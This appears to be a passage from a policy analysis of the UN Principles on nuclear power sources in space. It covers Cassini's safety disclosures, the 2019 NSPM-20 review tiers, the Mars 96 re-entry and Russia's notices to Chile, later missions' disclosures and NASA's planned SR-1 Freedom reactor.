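Principle 4 asks a launching state to tell the UN how to obtain the published results of its safety assessment. Mirmina and Den Herder write that NASA routinely sends its impact statements to the State Department and, for nuclear missions, asks the department to forward them to the relevant UN bodies. They describe this as general practice and do not say whether or when the UN received Cassini's statement.

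If NASA followed this practice, other governments could read the same statements as the American public, which would probably satisfy Principle 4 even without the full assessment. Foreign governments had no part in the review that GAO describes, although the European and Italian space agencies were partners in the mission.

### What a reader could check

A careful reader can use the published figures to find real problems without NASA's help. For example, the table's total leaves out one possible accident. If Cassini had failed on the way to Saturn, it could have drifted around the Sun and hit the Earth decades or even thousands of years later. NASA put the chance of this at 1 in 5 million. It assumed roughly the same consequences as for a flyby crash, because nobody knew how the generator materials would behave after so long in space. Including this accident, at 120 deaths, would raise the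 risk of the whole mission by about a tenth.

This makes little practical difference, and NASA disclosed the accident elsewhere in the same chapter. But it shows that publication lets outsiders check whether the parts add up. They can also compare successive versions, which reveals the hundredfold rise in the launch estimates. NASA had promised in 1995 to review the statement if later analyses differed significantly, so it could not easily have withheld the new figures.

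Readers could not check the inputs, such as the contractors' assumption about how often the capsules would break. They could not crash-test a plutonium capsule or run the contractors' simulation program, and according to Shockley the full safety analysis is not public. GAO calls the Energy Department's safety report "published", but its footnote cites only an updated executive summary, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

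Cassini passed the Earth safely and reached Saturn in 2004, but its success does not show that NASA estimated the risk of a crash correctly. The spacecraft would almost certainly have passed safely even if a crash had been a hundred times more likely than NASA estimated.

Openness has also declined in one respect. The safety analysis and the panel's evaluation for Galileo, launched in 1989, are public. Shockley found that neither document is available for Cassini or for the later plutonium missions New Horizons, which flew to Pluto, and the Mars rovers launched in 2011 and 2020. These missions still had public impact statements, but outsiders cannot compare them with the full analysis or the panel's criticisms.

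### The 2019 reform

Under the old system, Cassini and later missions took between four and eight years to get from the environmental statement to the panel's final report. In August 2019 President Trump replaced that system with National Security Presidential Memorandum 20 (NSPM-20), partly to save time and money. Alexander Gilbert, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, calls the memorandum a major effort at reform but only a basic framework.

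Under NSPM-20's safety targets, the chance that an accident gives any member of the public more than 250 mSv should be below 1 in 100,000. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for doses between 50 and 250 mSv, and 1 in 100 for lower doses. American specialists had asked for such a standard in 1991. The targets are far more permissive than a limit of 1 mSv a year, but they specify how unlikely a serious accident must be, which Principle 3 does not.

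The memorandum also sorts government missions into three tiers.

| Tier | What puts a mission in it | Board review | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactivity of up to 100,000 times an IAEA transport limit | Not required | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
| II | More radioactivity than that; or at least a 1-in-a-million chance that someone receives 50 to 250 mSv; or a reactor with low-enriched uranium | Required | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
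| III | More than a 1-in-a-million chance that someone receives over 250 mSv; or a reactor with any other fuel | Required | Director of the White House science office, who may refer it to the President |

The highly enriched uranium that the Principles require for reactors therefore triggers the strictest American review. The Secretary of Transportation decides whether to authorize a private launch and may ask for a board review.

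A permanent Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board replaced the temporary panels. Like them, it advises but cannot block a launch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now a full member, and the State and Transportation departments have joined. The board's charter and working guide are public, unlike the 1995 and 1996 revisions of the old directive. If members disagree, a minority report goes to both the White House science office and the agency sponsoring the mission.

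In other ways the board is weaker than the panel that reviewed Cassini. NSPM-20 directs it to judge the quality of the safety analysis and find significant gaps, but does not task it with repeating the analysis or conducting its own. The board's guide still permits small calculations and suggests 20 hours of work as a possible limit. A separate group reviews each mission, and the sponsoring agency selects that group's chair. The government can also restrict who takes part in a review for national security reasons, which could exclude the more distant agencies from reviews of the missions the public knows least about.

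Reading someone else's analysis can reveal a missing accident or a poorly supported assumption, and it takes much less work than repeating the analysis. But the 1968 panel identified the Apollo generator's weakness through its own analysis, and the Cassini panel obtained its lower estimates in the same way. A board that mostly reads other people's analyses will find it harder to discover that a plausible calculation is wrong. Its broader membership makes it somewhat more independent than the old panel, but that independence is less useful without the time to redo the calculations. Neither body could give a foreign government the assurance that an international inspection would, because both answer to the government that wants to launch.

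NASA's published figures indicate roughly how Cassini would have been classified under the new rules. It carried about 150 times the plutonium allowed in Tier I. A flyby crash would have caused a dose far above 250 mSv, but its probability was 0.8 in a million, just below the threshold for Tier III. Adding the 0.2-in-a-million chance of a much later collision brings the total to exactly one in a million, which still does not exceed the threshold. Unless some rare launch accident could also have caused such a dose, Cassini would have been a Tier II mission. The head of NASA could then have approved the launch without White House approval, relying on a probability calculated by NASA's own laboratory.

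## Mars 96 and later missions: what other launching states disclosed

Russia lost Mars 96, a probe carrying plutonium, eleven months before Cassini left for Saturn. The loss was the first serious test of the duty to warn other countries. No warning went out before the probe fell, and the first forecasts afterwards were for the wrong object.

On 15 November 1996, the day before the launch of its Mars 96 probe, Russia told the UN Secretary-General that the probe would carry heat sources based on plutonium-238. The one-paragraph message, the United Nations' *Nota verbal de fecha 15 de noviembre de 1996* (1996), referred to the Principles, gave the total heat output as 153 watts and described the sources as leak-proof and very safe.

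It did not give the mass of the plutonium. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Safe Are Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* put it at 0.44 pounds, or 200 grams, and an online encyclopedia entry, daviddarling.info's *Mars 96*, at 270 grams. The heat output supports the higher figure. A gram of plutonium-238 undergoes about 6.3 × 10¹¹ decays a second. Each decay releases 5.59 million electronvolts, according to Lee (2003), in *Nuclear and Radioisotopic Power in Space*, or 9.0 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Therefore:

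heat per gram = 6.3 × 10¹¹ × 9.0 × 10⁻¹³ = 0.57 watts

mass = 153 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 270 grams

That is about 4,600 curies, roughly a quarter of what SNAP-9A released in 1964 and a little over 1 per cent of Cassini's load.

Russia also did not say where other governments could read its safety assessment, although Principle 4 calls for this. The message could hardly have reached them in time, because the UN did not issue it as a document until 20 November, three days after the probe had fallen.

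### Four hours from launch to re-entry

A Proton rocket launched Mars 96 from Baikonur at 20:49 UTC on 16 November and put it into an orbit about 160 kilometres up. The rocket's fourth stage should have fired again to send the probe to Mars, but it produced almost no thrust. The probe separated as programmed, unfolded its solar panels and fired its own engine, but it did not have enough fuel to reach Mars. This left it in an orbit that dipped to about 87 kilometres, where the air is thick enough to bring a spacecraft down quickly. Russian stations received its signals on the second orbit, and controllers prepared to move it to a safer one. The stations received no signals on the third orbit, and Russian trackers could not find the probe on the fourth.

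This account comes from Igor Lissov, a Russian space journalist who drew on a news conference at the Russian Space Agency. It appears in *Mars-96 Sleeps With The Fishes* (Oberg, 1996), a collection of newsgroup posts by James Oberg, who had also followed Cosmos 1900. The collection includes a press release from US Space Command, which tracked objects in orbit.

American sensors recorded an object entering the atmosphere at 00:49 UTC on 17 November, four hours after the launch. Space Command had no sign that anything was wrong, so its analysts took the object for a spent rocket stage. They kept tracking the one object left in orbit. When it became clear that the mission had failed, they assumed that object was the probe with the fourth stage still attached, but it was only the fourth stage.

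That morning Russia asked the Americans, through NASA, to help find the probe. Space Command first forecast that the remaining object would come down over Australia, and the Americans passed their forecasts to the Russian and Australian governments. The fourth stage fell into the Pacific at about 01:20 UTC on 18 November. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996) reported the next day that the fears for Australia had proved unfounded.

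On 18 November Russia announced that the probe had probably re-entered more than a day earlier. Space Command rechecked its data and concluded that the object it had recorded at 00:49 was Mars 96. Any surviving pieces would have landed in a strip about 50 miles wide and 200 miles long, centred some 20 miles east of Iquique, Chile, and reaching from the Pacific to the Bolivian border area. American officials told Russia, Chile and Bolivia this on 27 November, ten days after the re-entry, and told the public two days later.

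Russia and the United States each had part of the evidence. Russian controllers could tell from the probe's transmitter that it had separated, and the Americans had recorded the re-entry without knowing what had re-entered.

### The warnings compared with Principles 5 to 7

Under Principle 5, the launching state should warn the countries concerned as soon as it knows of a malfunction. Russian stations last heard from Mars 96 less than two hours before it fell, so even a prompt warning would have given little time to prepare. Russia's silence the next day is harder to excuse. Oberg accused the Russians of knowing that the probe had separated, and suspecting that it had already come down, while they let Washington alarm Australia. Lissov's account supports the charge that they knew about the separation. But Russia had asked for help finding the probe, which suggests that its officials were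 unsure where it was. Confusion could therefore explain their silence just as well as concealment.

Russia's formal notice, the United Nations' *Nota verbal de fecha 18 de noviembre de 1996* (1996), came after both objects had fallen. It put the probe's re-entry between 01:00 and 02:00 UTC and its remains in the Pacific. The American time is 11 minutes before that window opens, long enough for a spacecraft in low orbit to travel about 5,000 kilometres. Principle 5 also calls for orbital data and for the amount and probable physical form of the nuclear material. Russia gave none of these in the notice, but repeated that the plutonium sources would not break up in any unforeseen circumstances.

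On 20 November Chile told the UN that it was worried about possible damage and asked for cooperation and more information. The UN office in Vienna sent it Russia's two messages the next day. After the American revision, Chile repeated its request in the United Nations' *Nota verbal de fecha 29 de noviembre de 1996* (1996) and reported that debris had apparently landed on its mainland.

Russia then gave a fuller explanation, which Chile forwarded in the *Note verbale dated 6 December 1996 from the Permanent Mission of Chile* (United Nations, 1996). Russian analysts still placed the debris in the Pacific, but now "in the region of the Chilean coast", and accepted that the power sources could have reached the surface. They wrote that each plutonium capsule had two protective layers and had passed tests for heat, explosions, impact and immersion in water. The head of the Russian Space Agency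 planned to meet the ambassadors of Chile, Peru, Bolivia and Argentina on 2 December, and Russia offered to answer questions.

This roughly satisfies Principle 6, which asks the launching state to respond promptly to requests for further information. The response also came faster than in 1978, when Canada waited two months for basic facts about the reactor. But Russia listed the tests without giving their results, and said that the seal on the capsules "cannot be broken". NASA instead published the probability that Cassini's generators would release plutonium.

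The Russian and American positions were closer than they seem. If the strip ran exactly from southwest to northeast, about a third of it lay over the sea.

Under Principle 7, countries with tracking stations should share what they know once they are notified of an expected re-entry. Russia gave no notice before Mars 96 fell, so the duty arguably never applied. According to Oberg, the United States still offered to help Australia search if debris landed there, and Chileans noticed that they did not get the same treatment after debris had probably landed in Chile.

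### Nobody is known to have recovered the plutonium

Principle 7 also asks the launching state to offer help after a re-entry, including help finding the debris. A year later Oberg wrote that, as far as he knew, neither Russia nor the United States had searched or warned local people. Chileans searching unofficially for the capsules told him that their government had hindered them. Another member of the newsgroup replied that Russia could not enter Chile or Bolivia uninvited and that neither had asked for help. The UN documents partly contradict this, because Chile asked the UN for cooperation, though not specifically for a Russian search team.

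The strip covered about 26,000 square kilometres, a fifth of the area searched after Cosmos 954. But the Canadian search depended on aircraft detecting strong radiation from fission products. An intact plutonium capsule gives off little penetrating radiation, so the same method would probably have failed in the Andes. If the capsules stayed sealed, the main danger was that someone would pick one up and break it open. Photographs of the hardware would have helped prevent this, and Oberg's Chilean contacts told him that the only ones published in Chile came from him.

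In a later article, Oberg cited many eyewitness reports and argued that the plutonium was almost certainly still in the Andes. Space Command officials had told him it was "probable" that people who saw a fireball cross the coast had seen the probe. Flight International reported that wreckage had been found in Bolivia, south of the Uyuni salt flat and 100 kilometres from Chile. No other known account confirms the find, and the site is well outside the American strip. The number of lost devices is also unclear. Furniss, a space journalist, counted four generators on the probe's two small landers, while Oberg wrote of eighteen small batteries, possibly because he counted individual capsules.

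### What later missions put on record

The United States has since sent the UN short notices that cite Principle 4 and explain how to obtain the safety assessment results. The United Nations' *Note verbale dated 19 October 2011* (2011) covers the Mars rover Curiosity, and the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 28 July 2020* (2020) covers Mars 2020. In both, the United States provides the information "respecting the spirit of principle 4", which is consistent with its 1992 refusal to treat the Principles as its standard. An earlier notice, the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 2005/12/19 from the Permanent Mission of the United States* (2005), almost certainly concerns New Horizons, which left for Pluto a month later.

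Curiosity's notice came about five weeks before launch, but the one for Mars 2020 came only two days before. NASA's environmental impact statement for Mars 2020 had been public for years, so the late notice made no difference to anyone who followed the agency's work, but a government that relied on the UN for this information would have had only two days to read it before launch.

China launched the Chang'e 3 lander and rover to the Moon in 2013, both with nuclear heaters. In early 2012 it had given COPUOS's technical subcommittee a discussion paper on nuclear safety, listed as the United Nations' *Workshop on the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space*. The paper mentioned the planned lander and rover and treated the choice of energy source as a central question.

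No detailed account appeared until the United Nations' *Safety Practices of Space Nuclear Power Sources in China* (2016). China reported that the heaters had passed nine kinds of safety test, including free fall, high-temperature impact and corrosion by seawater. Workers fitted the heaters only after the spacecraft was on the launch tower. The highest dose any of them received was 2.16 mSv, less than the 3.1 mSv that a Chinese resident received from natural sources in a year. A government panel carried out the safety reviews. Before the launch, the authorities evacuated people whom "careful analysis" had shown might be affected.

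China assessed the risks to the public before launch, but it is not known to have published the results. Even the 2016 paper omits the amount of plutonium, the probability of an accident and the dose a member of the public might receive. The worker doses cover normal handling, which is easier to assess than an accident.

Chang'e 4, launched in 2018, carried heaters and generators that China had developed with Russia, according to the Outer Space Institute. That year, China gave the technical subcommittee a general presentation on nuclear safety research. Go Taikonauts (2019) lists a talk China gave on the mission's status in February 2019, after the launch. India's Chandrayaan-3, launched in 2023, carried two heaters that ran on americium-241 because plutonium-238 was scarce.

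It is debatable whether the Principles apply to missions that carry only heaters. Chernykh thinks they do, but the preamble refers to nuclear sources that generate electricity. China wrote that it had "closely referred to" the Principles for Chang'e 3 but did not say whether it considered itself covered by them.

The table lists the main missions since 1992.

| Mission | Nuclear source | Safety assessment public before launch? | Secretary-General informed before launch? | Where to find the document |
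|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars 96 (Russia, 1996) | Generators and heaters | No record found | Yes, one day before | United Nations, A/AC.105/647 |
| Cassini (US, 1997) | Generators and heaters | Yes, impact statements | No record found | NASA |
| Spirit and Opportunity (US, 2003) | Heaters | Yes, impact statement | No record found | NASA |
| New Horizons (US, 2006) | Generator | Yes, impact statement | Almost certainly, one month before | United Nations, A/AC.105/864 |
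| Curiosity (US, 2011) | Generator | Yes, impact statement | Yes, five weeks before | United Nations, A/AC.105/1012 |
| Chang'e 3 (China, 2013) | Heaters | No record found | No record found | Later account: United Nations, A/AC.105/C.1/2016/CRP.12 |
| Chang'e 4 (China, 2018) | Generators and heaters | No record found | No record found | No record found |
| Mars 2020 (US, 2020) | Generator | Yes, impact statement | Yes, two days before | United Nations, A/AC.105/1233 |
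| Chandrayaan-3 (India, 2023) | Heaters | No record found | No record found | No record found |
| Luna 25 (Russia, 2023) | Generator | No record found | No record found | No record found |

A table entry of "No record found" does not prove a breach. UNOOSA's *Space Treaty Implementation* explains that states report their pre-launch safety assessments under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty. The table is not based on a full search of those notices, which may fill some of its gaps. A government may also have published an assessment in its own language without telling the UN.

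Every American mission in the table had a public impact statement, which American law requires, but no assessment turned up for any of the other five. China's paper suggests one reason, since it describes Chang'e 3 as an application of the 2009 Safety Framework, which does not require a state to publish anything before launch. The chair of COPUOS's nuclear working group, with France and the European Space Agency, identified this difference in a 2020 analysis and concluded that publication and the scrutiny it brings could add to safety, according to the United Nations' *Draft report on the implementation of the Safety Framework* (2022).

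### Testing Russia's claim that it complies

In 2020 Russia told the same working group that its practice complied with the principles and criteria for safe use in the Principles, a claim that outsiders can test only in part.

Russia informed the UN Secretary-General before launching Mars 96, but it did not explain how to obtain the safety assessment and gave no warning before the probe fell. This can fairly be called partial compliance in difficult circumstances.

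Russia's approval procedure is also partly public. A United Nations review, A/AC.105/781, has five paragraphs on Russian launch approvals and nine on American ones. A description of the procedure can show who has to approve a launch, but not whether the analysis behind a particular approval was sound.

The claim about the capsules is the hardest to check. If they had burned up, instruments in the upper atmosphere might have detected plutonium-238, as they did after SNAP-9A. Finding an intact capsule would settle the matter. Without either piece of evidence, an outsider would need the test results, the capsule design, and the speed and angle at which the probe entered the atmosphere. Russia gave Chile only a list of tests and its assurance that the capsules had passed them.

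The claim is also hard to disprove because the rules are flexible. In its draft, the working group reported no significant difficulties in applying the Safety Framework. Members were still debating whether to extend this finding to the Principles and to add the words "especially due to the flexibility they allow". A state can meet a flexible rule in many ways, so other countries learn little about what it did when it says that it complies.

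### Did the Principles change what states did?

According to Lee, six of the eleven Principles restate duties that states already had under treaties. The new obligations are in Principles 3 to 5, on design, safety assessments and warnings, so any change in states' conduct should be most visible there.

The Principles' influence is hard to find in American design and review. The United States already built its generators to survive re-entry before the Principles were adopted, and it kept its own review process. Chernykh argues that soft law works partly through national legislation, but the American law she describes dates from 1969 and the regulations under it from 1978. Both came before the Principles, which recommended something similar to other countries.

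Warnings did not steadily improve either. In 1982 the Soviet Union informed the UN one day after Cosmos 1402 failed, weeks before the satellite fell. In 1996, four years after the General Assembly adopted the Principles, Russia gave notice only after Mars 96 had re-entered. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Mars 96 fell within hours. But it shows that the Principles were neither necessary for early notice nor enough to ensure it. The General Assembly had asked for such warnings in 1978, so an earlier non-binding text may have influenced Soviet conduct.

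The largest safety improvement came four years before the Principles, when the Soviet Union stopped launching reactor satellites. The last one was launched in March 1988, a month before controllers lost contact with Cosmos 1900. This timing suggests that the near-accident influenced the decision more than the UN talks did, although cost, easing Cold War tensions and foreign criticism may all have contributed. The final text would not have required the Soviet Union to stop, since Principle 3 allows a reactor in low orbit if a reliable system can move it higher after its mission.

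The UN's files contain the best evidence that the Principles had an effect. Before launching Mars 96, Russia announced that it would carry plutonium and cited the Principles as its reason for giving notice. The Soviet Union is not known to have given such notice for any of its radar satellites, though disclosure was easier for Mars 96 because it was an openly civilian mission. The United States rejected much of the text, but it sends notices that refer to Principle 4 by number. When Chile raised concerns about debris, Russia defended its capsules by citing the Assembly's resolution, so the two governments at least had a common standard to discuss.

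These changes are real but took little effort. A government can write a notice in a few hours, whereas a new generator or an independent review takes years and money, and there is little sign that the Principles led to either. The Principles seem to have influenced what governments told the UN more than how they built and checked their spacecraft.

States have launched only radioisotope devices since the Cold War, as Gilbert explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, so the rules for reactors have not been tested. No government has yet had to show, under the Principles, that its reactor would stay off until it reached orbit or that its disposal orbit was high enough.

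## SR-1 Freedom: a reactor planned for 2028 under rules from 1992

NASA plans to launch Space Reactor-1 (SR-1) Freedom, a spacecraft with a reactor on board, towards Mars in December 2028. The mission may be the first practical test of the reactor rules. The United States has not flown a reactor since 1965, Klotz reports in *NASA Aims To Demonstrate Nuclear Electric Propulsion In Late 2028*. That reactor, SNAP-10A, ran in Earth orbit for 43 days until an electrical part failed, according to the Outer Space Institute. SR-1 is so unlike the reactors of 1992 that the Principles may not cover it. If they do, its fuel breaks one of their rules.

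### NASA's plan in late 2026

NASA administrator Jared Isaacman presented the mission on 24 March 2026. The plan followed a December 2025 executive order that called for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and for the first parts of a lunar outpost by 2030, according to Nuclear News' *NASA announces plan for space nuclear propulsion by 2028* (2026).

NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* describes a spacecraft of about 12 tonnes whose reactor supplies 20 kilowatts of electricity. The reactor heats a gas, which spins a turbine connected to a generator. Radiators then cool the gas and a compressor returns it to the reactor, completing a closed Brayton cycle. The electricity powers a Hall thruster, which uses electric and magnetic fields to push charged atoms out of the spacecraft. The thrust is weak, but the thruster needs so little propellant that it can run for months. SR-1's main body also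 generates 48 kilowatts from solar arrays, more than twice as much as the reactor.

NASA mainly wants to show that a reactor can propel a spacecraft in this way. The rocket will send SR-1 directly onto a path away from Earth, and the reactor will start only after the spacecraft has left Earth orbit. Controllers will raise the power gradually, collect data and shut the reactor down. The solar arrays will then power SR-1 on the cruise to Mars, where it will release a capsule with three small helicopters that will look for ice. After that, controllers plan to restart the reactor. This flight plan comes from Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026).

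The design is still changing. On 24 November 2026, NASA (2026) announced that a major review had fixed key elements of the spacecraft, including a shorter boom between the reactor and the rest of the craft, which better shielding made possible. The engineers have not decided how long the reactor will run or how much power it will deliver, so the 20 kilowatts may change. The Idaho National Laboratory is designing the reactor, and in October NASA (2026) announced contract actions for the power module. The American Nuclear Society's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* reports that the Department of Energy has conditionally promised the fuel.

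NASA's mission page gives the spacecraft's weight, fuel and power but doesn't describe the safety review. It says SR-1 will "set regulatory and launch precedent", so whatever NASA publishes about this reactor may become the standard for later ones. The planned launch is only 33 months after the announcement, whereas Cassini and later plutonium missions needed at least four years just to get from the environmental statement to the review panel's final report. The 2019 reform was meant to shorten that process. A conference paper from the United Nations (2024) adds that the old process discouraged safety evaluators from working with designers early, which would be a serious problem for a design as unsettled as this one.

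### How the plan compares with the Principles

| Rule in the Principles | NASA's plan for SR-1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They cover electricity for purposes other than propulsion | The reactor powers a thruster | Probably outside their scope |
| They cover systems broadly like those of 1992 | More electricity, a turbine and a different fuel | Debatable |
| Nuclear power only where other sources would not work "in a reasonable way" | Solar arrays power the cruise to Mars | Depends on what counts as the mission |
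| Only highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel | Low-enriched uranium | Conflict |
| Reactor off until it reaches its operating orbit or interplanetary path | It starts after leaving Earth orbit | Complies, if NASA keeps to the plan |
| No accidental start after an explosion or a fall into water | No details on the mission page | Open |
| Publish the safety assessment before launch | Launch is two years away | Not yet due |

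Benko and colleagues regretted that the Principles exclude propulsion, and SR-1 is the kind of case that worried them. An American lawyer could argue that the Principles do not apply to it. A critic could reply that the reactor only makes electricity, as Soviet reactors did, and that an accident would be no different if the electricity powered a radar. The critic's point is a good reason to change the rule, but the preamble refers to the purpose of the power, and SR-1's purpose is propulsion.

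Whether SR-1 resembles the systems of 1992 is a closer question. It would produce at least four times as much electricity as any reactor that has flown. But radioactivity builds up with heat, not electricity, and a turbine wastes less heat than the devices on Soviet satellites. If it converts 20 to 30 per cent of the heat, which is an assumption, the reactor needs

20 ÷ 0.3 to 20 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 67 to 100 kilowatts of heat.

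A Soviet radar satellite's reactor produced about 100. SR-1 may therefore be quite similar to the older reactors in the respect that matters most for safety.

If the Principles apply, NASA would be using a fuel they forbid. NASA has no duty under them to publish an assessment or warn other countries if they do not apply. The United States could avoid saying whether they apply by sending the UN another notice that respects "the spirit" of Principle 4, as it did for its Mars rovers. This seems most likely, though it is a guess. The binding 1986 convention on early notification would still apply to an accident.

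### A fuel rule that points the wrong way

SR-1 will use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which the Outer Space Institute defines as uranium with 10 to 20 per cent uranium-235. Anything above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched. NASA also requires HALEU in its studies of lunar reactors, because highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs.

The negotiators of 1992 wanted to keep more dangerous fuels out of space. HALEU is consistent with that aim because most of it is uranium-238, which is even less radioactive than uranium-235, but it makes the core heavier. A core containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 needs about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment and 127 kilograms at 19.75 per cent. In practice, a HALEU core needs still more, because uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

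The larger quantity weakens the security case for HALEU. The Outer Space Institute cites a 2024 paper in *Science* by Scott Kemp and colleagues, who warned that new reactors on the ground would use hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU, and that the fuel for one such reactor could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima. They suggested applying the security rules for highly enriched uranium to any uranium enriched above 10 to 12 per cent. HALEU is still harder to turn into a weapon than the highly enriched uranium the Principles require.

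COPUOS wrote its fuel rule for safety, but the rule required a material that other officials were trying to keep out of circulation. According to the Outer Space Institute, no forum, including COPUOS and the IAEA, has a mandate to consider safety, security and the spread of nuclear weapons together. The choice of fuel also affects American review, because a reactor that uses HALEU usually avoids the strictest tier.

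### Does the mission need a reactor?

NASA's own flight plan makes it hard to claim that SR-1 needs nuclear power to reach Mars, because the solar arrays will do most of the work. Mars is on average 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If the arrays produce 48 kilowatts near the Earth, they should still produce about

48 ÷ 1.52² ≈ 21 kilowatts

at Mars, roughly as much as the reactor.

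NASA would presumably answer that the mission is to test the reactor, which solar panels cannot do. This is true, but on that reading the restriction would allow every reactor test. A better defence is that later missions to darker places will need reactors, and a trial flight to Mars makes them safer. The Principles have no category for such a trial. American experts wanted to base the choice of power source on technical merit instead, and SR-1 would fit that wording much more easily.

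### What could come back to Earth

Starting the reactor only after departure removes most of the danger from a failed launch. The mission page does not list the fuel's mass, but even a tonne of highly enriched uranium, at 0.064 curies per kilogram, would contain only 64 curies, compared with 402,000 in Cassini's generators. HALEU is even less radioactive. A safety assessment would still have to show that the design prevents the reactor from starting accidentally.

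The reactor could also return to Earth later if SR-1 lost control on the way to Mars, because it would then circle the Sun on a path that kept coming back near the Earth's orbit. NASA found a similar accident very unlikely for Cassini, but no comparable estimate for SR-1 is known. The consequences would depend partly on how long the reactor had run, which engineers have yet to decide. Scaling the earlier estimate for the SAFE-400 down to 80 kilowatts of heat gives SR-1 about 400 curies of long-lived fission products after a year of operation, or 33 after a month.

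Analysts can study launch accidents now because the core will be fresh at launch whatever the engineers decide, but they cannot finish analyzing a later return until they know the reactor's run time.

### The revision that never came

Principle 11 committed COPUOS to reopening the text within two years. The UN working group's 2022 draft report notes that no other COPUOS resolution has a clause on "review and revision". By including it, COPUOS acknowledged that the technical rules would become outdated, but the clause set a deadline only for starting a review, and any change still needed consensus.

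In 2000 the technical subcommittee revived its working group on nuclear power sources and asked it to develop a framework for safety standards. The group spent several years comparing space reactors and generators with nuclear equipment on the ground. From 2003 it worked with the IAEA on a new document through a joint group of experts. Drafting ran from 2007 to February 2009. The IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards approved the document that April, and COPUOS endorsed it in June.

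Under the Safety Framework, governments should make sure that a mission has a good reason to use nuclear power, and prepare for emergencies. The organisations that run missions should build a strong safety culture. Engineers should design for safety and assess radiation risks. This guidance is general, so a designer can choose HALEU without breaking a rule.

Writing a second document also let the negotiators avoid a dispute over the Principles. A delegation that reopened the dose limit might have lost the clause on clean-up costs. No published record gives this as the motive, but delegations had feared in 1991 and 1992 that reopening one provision would lead to others being reopened.

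The Framework covers more kinds of nuclear power source than the Principles do. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee on its sixty-second session* (2025), it defines a nuclear power source as a device for "electrical power generation, heating or propulsion". This definition covers SR-1 and settles the old question of whether missions that carry only heaters are included. But the Framework aims to protect only people and the environment in the Earth's biosphere, while the Principles also contain provisions on the safety of people beyond it and on the contamination of space. Those provisions will matter more once astronauts live near a reactor.

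The Framework also lacks the duty to publish a safety assessment before launch. In their 2020 analysis, the working group's chair, France and the European Space Agency (ESA) considered this duty a strength of the Principles, but they found the Framework closer to current knowledge. They warned that applying the Principles rigorously could confuse engineers about safety, and that some of the old numerical limits might make a design worse. They still thought some of the Principles' more specific provisions, such as advance notice that a mission will use nuclear power, could be useful additions to the Framework.

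These positions are compatible, because a rule about uranium enrichment goes out of date when fuel technology or security policy changes, but a duty to publish does not depend on either. The drafters of the 2009 Framework could have dropped the enrichment rule and kept the duty to publish, and it is unclear why they did not. They may have seen publication as a political matter that the 1992 Principles already covered, since the Framework supplements the Principles and does not repeal them.

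### Who thinks the rules are good enough

The United States argued in 2019 that the Framework satisfies the safety intent of the Principles and is sufficient guidance by itself. It said the guidance is general, so governments can adopt better methods as they gain experience. It cited its use of the Framework for the Mars rover Curiosity and other missions.

That experience is with plutonium generators. Curiosity had no core that might start a chain reaction in the sea and no fission products to store, so its success is weak evidence that the Framework is enough for a reactor. NASA also published Curiosity's environmental impact statement because American law required it, not because of the Framework.

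The draft report adds that the two countries with the most experience, evidently the United States and Russia, considered the Principles and the Framework together sufficient for their national systems. Other governments and organisations might find the two documents unclear. A country with decades of practice can use its own records to fill gaps in vague guidance, and it also has the most to lose from stricter rules. The whole working group nevertheless agreed that reactors needed further safety work.

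ESA shows how an organisation with less experience can use the Framework. Its safety policy, presented in 2019, applies all three levels of the guidance and covers launch approval, how to limit the consequences of accidents, and endorsement by ESA's member states. If endorsement means that member states must approve a mission, several governments would consider its safety before launch, although they would still be reviewing their own agency's project.

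### From France's proposal to another workplan

In 2016 France submitted a paper entitled "Proposal to revise the Principles". It requested an exploratory discussion on whether to update them, which then took place. The working group adopted a plan for 2017 to 2021 that included discussing how new knowledge might improve the Principles' "technical content and scope". The plan was extended to 2023 because of the pandemic and unfinished work. It led to the United Nations' *Final report on the implementation of the Safety Framework* (2023), issued that May, and a new plan for 2024 to 2028.

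UNOOSA's *Working Group on the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* lists the new plan's three objectives. Members are to help one another apply the Framework, to collect information about future uses of nuclear power in space, especially reactors, and to discuss what further action to recommend. None of the objectives mentions the Principles, although the discussion that led to the plan began as France's attempt to revise them.

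The wording on cooperation with the IAEA also became weaker. The 2022 draft included a proposal, in square brackets because it was not yet agreed, for a new joint expert group that would first organise a workshop. The adopted plan mentions only "appropriate activities" for collecting information, though it calls for a "critical analysis" of the safety implications where the draft called for an analysis.

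Progress has been slow. The group held two rounds of meetings in 2024 to discuss a questionnaire and agreed on it in February 2025. The group asks countries that have used nuclear power in space about difficulties with the Framework, their plans for reactors and any need for more guidance. Countries with no plans get four questions that all begin "Are you aware that". The group does not ask whether a government published a safety assessment for a past mission or would do so for a future one. It will use the answers only in anonymous, combined form, which may make governments more candid but will prevent anyone outside the process from comparing a country's answers with its conduct.

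In February 2025 the group also considered holding a workshop with the IAEA in 2026, possibly alongside the June session of COPUOS. Even if the group stays on schedule, its plan ends in 2028, the year NASA intends to launch SR-1. NASA may therefore set its precedent before COPUOS offers any new guidance.

### Reactors on the Moon

SR-1 is meant to prepare for Lunar Reactor-1, which would power NASA's planned base through the two-week lunar night. NASA wants to fly a reactor in space before it tries to land one on the Moon. In 2022 NASA and the Department of Energy intended to build a 40-kilowatt lunar plant and launch it by 2032, according to the Outer Space Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration raised the target to at least 100 kilowatts and moved the launch up to 2030. Jspace News reported a request for proposals from industry in November 2026.

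Russia and China are planning a joint International Lunar Research Station. A 2021 Chinese guide for partners describes it as a scientific base that could operate for long periods without people and might house them later. In March 2024 Russia said it was considering building a nuclear power plant on the Moon with China. The Outer Space Institute gives a power level and a date for the American reactor but neither for the Russian–Chinese one, and notes that some Western experts criticise China's secrecy about its lunar aims.

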